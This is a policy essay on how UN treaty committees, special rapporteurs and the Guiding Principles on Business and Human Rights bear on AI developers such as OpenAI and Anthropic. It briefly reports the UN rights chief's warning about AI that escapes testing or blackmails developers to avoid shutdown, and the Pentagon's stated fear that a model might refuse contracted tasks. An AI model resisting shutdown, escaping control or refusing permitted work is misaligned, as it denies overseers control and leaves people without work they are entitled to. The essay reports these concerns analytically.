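A test based on control over the source of harm suits AI better than one based on control over the victim. The United States has no power over a teenager in Jakarta, but it has considerable power over the company and data centres that produce the AI replies the teenager reads. However, the Committee developed the test for environmental damage. Emissions can cause harm without any further human decision, whereas many AI harms depend on what a user does next.

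Neither the United States nor China, the home states that matter most, accepts complaints under either treaty. France is the best candidate for a test case because it accepts both procedures and is home to Mistral. A user in Senegal harmed by a Mistral model would have to sue in France first and, if that failed, explain to the Committee in detail what French regulators could have known and done.

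### What the committees have written about AI and companies

Two texts of the children's committee deal most directly with companies. General Comment 16 (2013) tells states to require businesses to carry out due diligence on children's rights. It applies to companies' operations abroad if there is a reasonable link with the state, such as a registered office or main place of business there. General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, explicitly covers AI. It asks states to make companies assess their products' impact on children and publish the results, and to ban by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes. A legislature could adopt these recommendations almost word for word as duties for chatbot developers.

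The racial discrimination committee's General Recommendation 36 (2020) is mainly about policing. It warns that algorithms trained on biased police records will send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and recommends that states check such systems before and during use. For the companies that design them, it relies largely on states to encourage due diligence. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights took a firmer position that year in its comment on science, which calls for a law that imposes due diligence on private actors, "especially in the case of big technology companies", and requires them to prevent discrimination in the inputs and outputs of AI systems. China is bound by the covenant this committee monitors, so the committee can raise the point with it directly.

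All these texts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their general terms cover a chatbot, but none deals specifically with training data, dangerous capabilities or emotional dependence on a machine.

The committees' recommendations to individual governments have more often concerned police use of AI than the companies that develop it. In 2024 the Human Rights Committee told the United Kingdom to stop using facial recognition at protests. In 2018 the racial discrimination committee criticised China for mass surveillance that disproportionately targeted Uyghurs. Such recommendations affect a developer if the government stops buying its product, but they do not require the developer to change a model it sells to other customers.

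### Lost sessions and growing backlogs

The UN's cash shortage has further delayed already slow procedures. In 2025, six committees each cancelled one of their three annual sessions, which postponed at least 35 reviews of states, according to ISHR, a Geneva human rights organisation. The chair of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights told governments that the treaty bodies together lost over 30 percent of their meeting time that year (UN Geneva, 2026). The Human Rights Committee had warned that losing a session would mean nearly eight months without a meeting and longer waits for people with pending complaints (UN Geneva, 2025).

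The disruption continued in 2026. ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, updated in March, lists five committees whose sessions the UN was shortening by a week or more. The women's committee, which had 33 state reports waiting in May 2025, also had to cancel its summer 2026 session, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls*. Committees now have less meeting time for new AI problems, and they still have years-old complaints about torture and disappearances to consider.

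### How much the committees' decisions change

When the Human Rights Committee decides a complaint on the merits, it usually finds a violation. It had done so in 1,516 of its 1,765 Views by July 2024, according to its *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025). One member then follows up with the state, and the Committee grades each response from A (largely satisfactory) to E (contrary to the recommendation). The Committee acknowledges that it has too few staff to follow every case systematically, so the grades can't be used to calculate a reliable compliance rate.

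Many of the responses it does describe are poor. Turkmenistan received an E on every point after refusing to recognise conscientious objection to military service. Ukraine's supreme court turned down a prisoner who relied on the Committee's Views, saying they were only recommendations. Even a top grade may not change the outcome for the complainant. Sweden received an A on both counts after it reconsidered a family's asylum claims, as the Committee had asked, and rejected them again.

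There are also clear successes. In 1994 the Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and Australia's federal parliament passed a law that year to override the ban. In 2018 Spain's supreme court treated a decision of the women's committee as binding and awarded €600,000 to Ángela González Carreño, whose former husband had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit. After the women's committee published its inquiry on Northern Ireland, the British Parliament passed a law in 2019 requiring the government to carry out the recommendations on abortion. Colombia has had a statute since 1996 for compensating people who win before certain international bodies, though the Committee's report describes claimants still seeking payment years later.

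Lithuania is a more ambiguous example. In 2014 the Committee found a violation in its lifetime ban on impeached presidents sitting in parliament, and it closed the case as satisfactorily implemented after Lithuania amended its constitution to end the ban. But the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding, had already ruled against the ban in 2011, so the amendment cannot be credited to the Committee alone.

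The committees therefore have some power, but it depends on a national parliament or court choosing to act on their findings. In Australia and Britain, campaigners already had support in the legislature, and the committee's finding gave them a legal argument and a reason to act quickly. A finding that France or Canada had failed to protect people from a chatbot could help campaigners there in the same way, and any resulting statute would bind the developer. Americans cannot obtain such a finding because their government does not let the committees hear individual complaints.

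## UN special rapporteurs and letters to companies

UN treaty committees write only to governments, but a special rapporteur can write directly to a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek and ask what it is doing about a harm. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a theme or a country. The Council has about sixty such mandates, which the UN calls its "special procedures". Most belong to one person, but a few belong to groups of five, including the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which the Council created in 2011.

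The Human Rights Council creates each special rapporteur's mandate by resolution, so a rapporteur can take up a case in any country, whether or not it has ratified a human rights treaty. This matters most in the United States and China, where nobody can bring an individual complaint to a treaty committee.

A special rapporteur's letter to a company has less force than a treaty committee's appeal to a state, because the state chose to join the treaty and the company has made no such commitment. The rapporteur relies mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to respect rights but are not law.

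### How a complaint becomes a public letter

Anyone can submit a complaint through an online form, including a campaign group that represents no particular victim. Under the Council's 2007 code of conduct for the experts, the allegations must not be manifestly unfounded or politically motivated, must come from a victim or someone with direct or reliable knowledge, and cannot rest on press reports alone. Complainants do not have to go to court first, a requirement that defeated the climate complaint by Greta Thunberg and the other children.

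The experts choose which complaints to pursue and are not obliged to act on any. Several often sign the same letter. In an "allegation letter", they set out what they have heard, say that they are not prejudging whether it is true, and end with questions. If the danger is imminent, they can send an "urgent appeal" instead. They often write to the company's home state as well.

The recipient normally has 60 days to answer. The UN then publishes the letter, with any reply, in an online database. Letters about a law or a general policy can become public after 48 hours. The experts hold no hearing and cannot order anything. If they find an answer unconvincing, they can write again, issue a press release or raise the matter in a report to the Council.

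A teacher in Winnipeg whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted criminal could write to the rapporteur on privacy on the day she finds out. The rapporteur would probably not send a letter on her behalf, because one person's false biography competes with reports of torture and killings. A group that had collected two hundred such cases would have a better chance. Either could complain about a model that is still in training, since the procedure does not require a product to be on sale.

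### How technology companies have responded

Most of the experts' letters go to governments, but some have gone to large technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN experts urge X (formerly Twitter), Meta, Telegram & Google to address* describes four letters that the Working Group and several special rapporteurs sent on April 18, 2024. The experts had received reports that the platforms were spreading hate speech and incitement while censoring Palestinian voices. They asked each company to explain the alleged cases and describe its human rights due diligence, which is how a company finds, prevents and reports harm it may do to people's rights. They also wrote to the United States and the United Arab Emirates, where the four companies are based.

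The letters became public on June 16, about 60 days after the experts sent them. Google replied publicly, and Meta did so on August 29, more than four months after the experts wrote. The Centre, a non-governmental organisation that tracks companies' conduct, lists no public reply from X or Telegram. It adds that companies in this group had also ignored some of the Working Group's earlier requests.

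X Corp received another letter on December 30, 2025, from Mary Lawlor, then the special rapporteur on human rights defenders. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had bought X nine months earlier. According to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *X Corp*, Lawlor asked six questions, including how X makes sure that automated or AI-assisted moderation does not suppress activists' posts from conflict zones and how it handles government requests to remove content. She also recommended that X rebuild a team with human rights expertise, which the company had lost in the layoffs after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. She published the letter after 48 hours, and by April 2026 X had not replied.

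Lawlor wrote that companies "are obliged to respect international human rights law", a stronger claim than most international lawyers would make. Earlier in the letter she had used the more accurate wording of the Guiding Principles, that companies are "expected" to carry out due diligence. A company's lawyers will notice the difference, and they can advise it not to reply because it faces no penalty for staying silent.

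The largest batch of letters to companies in recent years came from Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Before she published a report in mid-2025 on businesses that she said were profiting from Israel's occupation, she notified more than 45 companies and other organisations of her allegations, and 15, about a third, responded. This rate may not be typical, because few companies want to discuss Gaza in public, but together with the 2024 letters it suggests that a developer that does not answer would be one of many. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which sends companies its own requests for comment on allegations of abuse, gives OpenAI a response rate of 15 percent.

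### The climate complaint against OpenAI

On December 3, 2026, ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, and Leitmotiv, a European think tank that studies the digital economy, submitted a complaint about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions to independent experts. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures* identifies these experts as the Working Group and the special rapporteur on climate change. News coverage, including Woollacott's *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) and Euronews' *Does AI breach human rights?* (2026), called the complaint a legal action before the Human Rights Council. That is not quite right, because no court is involved and the Council's 47 governments will not rule on the complaint.

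According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), the complainants argue that OpenAI's business contributes to harm to many rights, including those to life, food, water, health and housing, and the rights of Indigenous peoples. They say that the company has published neither a clear plan for reducing its emissions nor any information on how its contribution to climate change affects human rights. They want the experts to clarify what responsibilities OpenAI has over climate change and what it must tell the public, and they are not asking for money.

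Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could release an additional 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030, and compares this five-year total with the annual emissions of Norway and Ireland combined. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to about 23 million tonnes a year, or roughly 0.04 percent of the world's total. That is a lot for one company, but tracing any particular flood or crop failure to it would be very hard. OpenAI also rents much of its computing power from other companies, so someone has to decide how much of a data centre's emissions to attribute to the tenant.

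*Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) wrongly describes the Guiding Principles, which are not binding, as among the legal standards that bind corporations. It also relies on the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion that climate change threatens human rights, but that opinion was about the duties of states. The complaint's argument about what OpenAI should disclose is stronger, because the Guiding Principles call for companies to account publicly for how they deal with their most serious effects on people.

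If the experts agree, they will next send OpenAI an allegation letter. ClientEarth has some reason to expect one. After it complained about the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Working Group and several rapporteurs wrote to Aramco in June 2023 about how its expansion plans affect human rights, and to banks that finance it. If OpenAI gets a similar letter and the usual 60 days to reply, the public will not see the exchange until well into 2027.

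### Reports on AI

The experts also write reports on a theme, which governments then debate in the Council or the General Assembly. In 2018, David Kaye, then the rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported on how AI shapes what people see online. In 2024, Ashwini K.P., the rapporteur on racism, reported on racial discrimination by AI systems.

The Working Group's 2025 report covers the governments and businesses that buy and use AI. At a meeting summarised in GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), the Working Group said that many of them use AI systems without adequate safeguards, and it urged states to make human rights due diligence mandatory. This could affect developers even without a new law on them. If a health ministry had to check a model for discrimination before buying it, it would ask the developer for test results and could write them into a contract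 that a court would enforce.

In 2025, the UN rapporteur on freedom of expression issued a joint declaration on AI and free expression with counterparts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. These four offices issue a joint declaration most years. The declarations are not binding, but the European Court of Human Rights has quoted earlier ones in its judgments, so it may also quote this one in a judgment that binds a state.

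### The High Commissioner's letter to AI developers

The special rapporteurs are easy to confuse with the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk. Türk runs the UN Human Rights Office, which supplies the rapporteurs' staff but cannot tell them what to conclude. He gets more attention than any rapporteur, but like them, he cannot give orders to a company.

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on digital technologies on June 18, 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report covers states' obligations throughout an AI system's life cycle, including training, and treats due diligence as the central idea.

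Türk was much blunter on September 7, when he told the Human Rights Council that, like some people inside the industry, he feared advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival, as GDN Online reported. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chain, to agree on things the technology must never do. He also said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, though press reports disagree on whether he named their companies. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) adds that he called for independent checks.

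A week later, on September 14, Türk put his demands in an open letter to states and AI developers. He wrote that everyone now depends on a few powerful firms to make good choices about AI, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked countries that host frontier developers to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to require human rights due diligence by law. He asked the United States and China in particular to align their rules, so that neither attracts developers by being laxer. He also asked states and companies to work out a plan together through international bodies.

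Most of this applies the duty to protect to AI. Türk said that the few states hosting these companies have "a particular obligation" to hold them to account. The US government disputes that it owes people abroad such a duty under the ICCPR, and the letter could not settle the question.

The companies' public reaction that week was mostly to an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published two days before Türk's letter. Amodei called on companies to slow down enough for safety measures to catch up, with outside evaluation of models and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI supported the proposal. Their support did not answer Türk, who welcomed the essay but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". A developer can back outside testing in general and still oppose a law that requires it to report incidents and lets a regulator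 punish it for failing to.

### Pressure from courts, investors and the press

ClientEarth and Leitmotiv hope that the UN experts' view will help them in court, and ClientEarth says the experts' backing would be a new tool against AI companies in courtrooms around the world. They have some grounds for this, since national judges sometimes interpret open-ended duties in their own law in the light of international standards. The Hague District Court did so in 2021, when it used the Guiding Principles to interpret Shell's duty of care under Dutch law and ordered the company to cut its emissions. But an appeal court set the order aside in 2024, and the case rested on a Dutch statute throughout. Türk said in November 2025 that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies could be held accountable for human rights abuses (UN News, 2025).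 A letter from the experts can give lawyers in such countries an argument, but they still need a domestic law to sue under.

The company's reply may be more useful to plaintiffs and regulators than the experts' letter. If a developer tells the UN that it tests every model for a certain danger, the statement goes into a public database. A plaintiff who later obtains the company's internal records can compare them with the statement, and a consumer protection agency may treat a false statement as deception. The experts therefore have good reason to ask narrow factual questions, though the same legal risk gives a cautious company good reason not to answer them.

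Investors are a plausible source of pressure on OpenAI in particular. Christiaan van Veen, a co-founder of Leitmotiv, points out that the company wants to go public. Companies that do so normally have to tell buyers about significant legal risks, and the lawyers drafting the disclosure would have to consider whether to include an unanswered UN letter. The Aramco case is not very encouraging, however. The experts also wrote to Aramco's banks, but the company has kept investing in oil and gas. Aramco's main shareholder is the Saudi state, so a company that depends on private capital might be more sensitive to this kind of pressure, but OpenAI has had little trouble raising money so far.

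Press coverage is the most reliable effect of a complaint, and it comes early. Reporters covered the OpenAI complaint on the day the groups filed it, before any expert had decided whether to act. Much of the publicity therefore came from the groups' own press work, and they could have gotten some of it by publishing Leitmotiv's estimate without filing a complaint.

### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

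In her 2025 report, Albanese named Palantir, a data company, and criticized Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for supplying cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. She urged the International Criminal Court and national courts to investigate executives and companies. On July 9, 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions against her under an executive order aimed at the International Criminal Court. Rubio accused her of antisemitism, which she denies, and of waging economic warfare against the United States and Israel. He also cited her letters to American companies, including technology companies, and called the letters threatening.

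Sanctions of this kind freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Banks elsewhere often refuse such customers too, because they depend on access to dollars. Türk called on the United States to reverse the decision.

A company probably could not have done this to her itself. In the 1990s companies in Malaysia sued the rapporteur on the independence of judges, Param Cumaraswamy, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that a 1946 convention protecting experts on UN missions made him immune from legal process for what he had said. The United States is a party to the same convention, and its government can argue that freezing assets is not a legal process. But the immunity exists so that experts can do their work without a state punishing them for it, and sanctions imposed partly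 for writing letters are hard to reconcile with that purpose.

Albanese's case is unusual because she wrote about a war in which the United States supports one side, and she called for prosecutions. A letter asking OpenAI about its carbon emissions is much less likely to provoke Washington. Still, the experts are unpaid, and many earn their living at universities with American funding or partners. Most frontier developers are American, so an expert writing to one now has to consider how the US government may respond, as well as whether the company will reply.

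## The UN Guiding Principles applied to an AI developer

UN experts usually apply the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) when they write to a company. The document sets out 31 principles in three parts. Principles 1 to 10 cover states' duty to protect human rights, 11 to 24 cover companies' responsibility to respect them, and 25 to 31 cover remedies, which may come from a court, a government complaints office or the company itself.

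The Principles are not law and create no enforcement body, but they have a wider scope than the treaties. Under Principle 12, every company should respect at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two 1966 covenants and the core standards of the International Labour Organization, regardless of which treaties its home state has ratified. So OpenAI should respect the right to health and DeepSeek the right to privacy, even though neither company's home state has ratified the covenant that protects that right.

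### The four steps of due diligence

A company meets this responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, which Principles 17 to 21 divide into assessing harm, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. Suppose a developer is building an agent that reads a user's email and manages their calendar.

Under Principle 18, the developer should work out whom the agent could harm and how. It should consider every human right, because a company can affect almost any of them. It should also consult the people at risk, including those who never chose to use the agent, such as people who write to its users. If the developer cannot reach them, it can ask human rights defenders or other independent experts. It should assess the agent again before any major change, such as a launch in a new country.

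Under Principle 19, the developer should act on the assessment's findings, which means giving them to staff with the authority and budget to change the agent. Under Principle 20, it should check whether the changes worked, partly by asking the people affected. Under Principle 21, it should be ready to explain publicly what it has done. If the risks are severe, it should publish formal reports with enough detail for outsiders to judge its response.

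Under the commentary on Principle 17, companies should start human rights due diligence as early as possible in a new activity. For an AI developer, that means when it chooses its training data, perhaps a year or more before the product goes on sale. A company may include this due diligence in its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to other people as well as to itself.

Under Principle 22, a company should also help to put right any harm it has caused or contributed to. The teacher in Winnipeg whom a chatbot calls a convicted criminal should therefore have somewhere to complain. Under Principle 31, the company should tell her the stages of the complaints process, roughly how long each takes and what outcomes are possible. A web form that sends only an automatic acknowledgement falls well short of this standard.

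The UN Human Rights Office applies the Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project, which announced three papers on generative AI in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023). A supplement, the project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, sorts harms by the right they affect, which gives a developer a checklist for Principle 18. *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (2024), a policy brief published by the UN, explains that this work and parallel work at the OECD apply due diligence to every company in the AI supply chain. Neither a developer nor the businesses that build on its model can therefore leave due diligence entirely to the other.

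### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. A company causes a harm when its own conduct brings it about, and it should then stop or prevent the harm. It contributes when its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do the harm. It should then end its contribution and use its "leverage", meaning its ability to change the other party's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm. It is directly linked when it has not contributed, but a customer, supplier or other partner does harm connected to the company's products or services. It should then use its leverage, but under the Principles it need not compensate the victims.

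The Principles predate today's AI, so the placements in this table are interpretations, and a developer could dispute some of them.

| Harm | Model developer | Cloud host | Company building on the model | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats a patient's diagnosis that the developer copied from the web | Causes | Linked | Linked, or contributes if it knew and kept selling | Not usually involved |
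| An employer's hiring software marks down applicants of one race | Contributes if it knew of the bias and gave no warning; otherwise linked | Linked | Contributes if it sold the software without testing for bias | The employer causes |
| A pupil makes a sexual image of a classmate | Contributes if it left out an obvious filter; otherwise linked | Linked | Contributes if it switched the filter off | The pupil causes, but the Principles cover only businesses |

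The same developer appears in all three classes, so it makes little sense to ask whether "AI companies" cause harm in general. A company also has an incentive to call itself merely linked to a harm, because it then owes the victims no remedy. The UN Human Rights Office limited this option in 2017, when it said in advice about banks that a bank that knows of a continuing harm linked to its lending and does nothing reasonable about it may in time be contributing to that harm. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that receives hundreds of reports about one customer and renews the contract.

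A cloud host can have considerable leverage over a customer even though it is usually only linked to the harm. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a review and in September cut off the unit's access to some Microsoft cloud and AI services.

### Ranking two harms before a release

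A company often finds more problems than it can fix at once. Under Principle 24, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to undo if the company waited. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide that the UN prepared with Ruggie, explains severity in terms of scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether the victims can be restored to their earlier position.

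In another example with the email agent, using invented numbers, testers find two faults a week before release. The agent sometimes shows colleagues the titles of a user's meetings. This leak would affect two million people, and the developer puts the chance of it happening at 90 percent. The agent can also be tricked into giving out home addresses. The developer estimates that there is a 5 percent chance of someone exploiting this fault, and that it would expose fifty people who are hiding from violent former partners.

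An ordinary risk calculation multiplies the probability of each fault by the number of people it would affect. This gives 1.8 million expected victims for the calendar leak (0.9 × 2,000,000) and 2.5 for the address fault (0.05 × 50). Even if the developer treats one exposed address as 10,000 times worse than one exposed meeting title, the address fault scores 25,000, about a seventieth of the leak's score, so the engineers would fix the calendar first.

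Under Principle 24, the developer would fix the addresses first. The title leak affects many people, but the harm is minor, and the developer can mostly repair it by hiding the titles again and apologising. The address fault affects few people but could get one of them killed. The number of people affected is part of severity, but it cannot turn a small harm into a grave one. Likelihood matters less, because the guide treats severity as the "predominant" factor and uses probability to help set the order only in some circumstances.

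The ranking only sets the order of work. The developer should still fix the leak, and it shouldn't release the agent with the address fault, because under Principle 19 it has to prevent harm it would cause or contribute to. Consultation would probably improve the fix. Staff at a women's refuge might point out that a violent man can find a woman from the name of her child's school, so a filter that removes only street addresses would not be enough.

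Some cases are harder to rank. If the calendar fault exposed two million people's medical appointments, both harms would be serious. The Principles give no rule for weighing the gravity of a harm against the number of people affected, so two careful companies could reasonably choose differently.

### Comparison with frontier safety frameworks

The largest developers already have their own procedures for deciding whether a model is safe to release, which they usually call frontier safety frameworks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers use them to check for a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

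The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both of the email agent's faults fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI might well catch them through its other staff and policies for privacy and misuse, but not through this framework. Human rights due diligence has no such minimum, so harm to a single person counts.

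The two processes also involve different people. Frontier safety teams mostly consult their own researchers and outside technical testers, including government institutes. This makes sense for biological weapons, where everyone is a potential victim and potential victims have no special knowledge of the danger. It works less well for discrimination or stalking, where the people at risk often know things that the engineers do not.

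The company frameworks are clearer than the Guiding Principles about when to stop a release. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability level, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Due diligence under the Principles has no equivalent threshold, so a company can describe a problem as reduced and launch anyway. However, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, whereas a rival's bad conduct is no excuse under the Principles.

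A developer could combine its capability thresholds with the Guiding Principles. A small chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic is also a top priority under Principle 24, because the harm would be grave, widespread and permanent. The company would keep its thresholds, look for smaller harms as well, and consult the people who might suffer them. *Overview of the Responsible AI Practitioner Guides*, from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, lists impact assessments and technical audits among existing "responsible AI" practices, so many of the necessary processes already exist.

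### What developers have published

Several large companies have adopted the Guiding Principles in writing. *Violations in the Shell* (2026), by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, reports what they told Amnesty in spring 2026 about their actions since then. Microsoft said that between September 2024 and April 2025 an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products over their full life cycle. Meta pointed to its annual human rights reports. Amazon said it had assessed its cloud business in 2025 and would draw up action plans, but Amnesty knows of none that it has published.

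OpenAI referred to its code of conduct for suppliers, its usage policies and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration when writing the principles it used to train Claude in 2023. Such documents can make a model less likely to produce abusive content, but they do not replace a human rights assessment because they barely address the people whose data went into the model or who label data for it.

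Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on May 5, 2026 about the military use of their models. OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's response. Anthropic was then suing the US government over military use, which may have made its lawyers cautious, but under the Guiding Principles companies should explain themselves when people raise concerns.

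In its reply, OpenAI (2026) named three limits in its agreement with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also promised technical guardrails and staff on site to watch for misuse. These commitments are leverage in the sense of Principle 19, and they are more specific than most corporate answers. But the letter mentions no human rights assessment of the military work and no consultation with people in places where the US military operates. OpenAI says only that it will work with the Pentagon to correct any breach it finds. The ban on "domestic" surveillance also does not protect people in other countries, whose rights a company should respect equally.

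The answer still improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. In April 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations* recorded that the company had not answered a request for comment on its alleged complicity in war crimes in Gaza.

### Amnesty's finding on training data

Amnesty's briefing *Unlawful by design* examined the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It concluded that systems built on unlawful web scraping (the automated copying of websites) are incompatible with the right to privacy. Amnesty wants states to ban such systems.

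Amnesty bases its argument on article 17 of the ICCPR, under which an interference with privacy must have a basis in clear law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate to it. Amnesty argues that copying billions of posts and images without the knowledge of the people in them can't be proportionate, and compares this copying with the face databases behind facial recognition. It adds that developers had a choice, since smaller specialised models need far less data.

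Amnesty International asked six developers to respond to this finding and reports the replies in *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI said it leaves out sources that collect large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify these claims. Meta said it lacked time for a detailed answer and sent links to its policies. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did not reply.

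The finding is strong on what developers fail to disclose but weaker on law. Amnesty relied on published research, press reports and company documents, and did not inspect any training data. It treats scraping as unlawful where a developer neither reveals its sources nor filters out personal data. OpenAI says it filters out some personal data, which is central to that test, but outsiders cannot check the claim. Article 17 also binds states, so whether a particular company's scraping is lawful depends on national privacy law. The briefing is still well founded as a complaint under the Guiding Principles. A company that collects data about most people online should be able to show that it considered the effect on them, and the developers have shown very little.

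### When a government wants the limits removed

Principle 23 covers conflicts between human rights and a government's demands. A company should obey the law wherever it operates, respect human rights, and look for ways to honour those rights when the law conflicts with them. If it can't respect them fully, it should respect them as far as circumstances allow and be able to show its efforts.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested something close to this. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to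 accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

*Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, treated the refusal as a sign that a major developer was trying to set limits on its own conduct. The refusal is a good example of Principle 19, since Anthropic used contract terms to prevent harm by a customer and accepted losing the customer when the terms failed. It fits Principle 23 less well. No law required Anthropic to sell to the Pentagon, and Hegseth was asking it to permit whatever American law permits. The conflict comes from the gap between American law and international standards. That gap is wide for surveillance because the United States denies that the ICCPR protects foreigners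 abroad.

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, like OpenAI's, protects Americans and leaves out everyone else. Claude has users in more than a hundred countries, and a term that mentioned them would have given them a stronger claim to protection. On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that AI is not yet reliable enough, an argument that could stop applying as models improve. Many campaigners want far stricter limits than either company offers. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies to stop supplying any AI for selecting and attacking targets.

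Anthropic sued on March 9. On the same day more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They called the limits that developers impose a "vital safeguard" in the absence of legislation, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (2026).

Courts have split on the designation, which Hegseth made under two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one of them as what Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, calls "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do business with it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.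 The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, and the court had not decided whether to grant it by November 20.

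Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves other companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Principle 23 does not protect them, because a company that follows it has to find a defence in national law. Anthropic relied on American rules about retaliation and procurement.

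### Whether voluntary rules change conduct

Critics of the Guiding Principles argue that companies follow the principles only when it suits them, and AI developers have done much that supports this criticism. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Neither company needed anyone's permission to make these changes, and nobody could sue to enforce the earlier commitments.

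There is also evidence that outside pressure can work. Anthropic kept its limits at great cost. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff during the dispute that he shared those limits. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. After a backlash, it added a term that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI CEO says company adding safeguards after criticism over Pentagon AI deal*. The word "intentionally" leaves room for accidental surveillance of Americans, but the company changed a signed contract within weeks. Microsoft also cut off the Israeli unit after press reports.

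In each of these cases, a newspaper, employees or customers were watching one well-known contract. Such attention is scarce and unlikely to reach a hiring tool that a small firm has built on someone else's model. Even where it succeeds, it does not compensate the victims.

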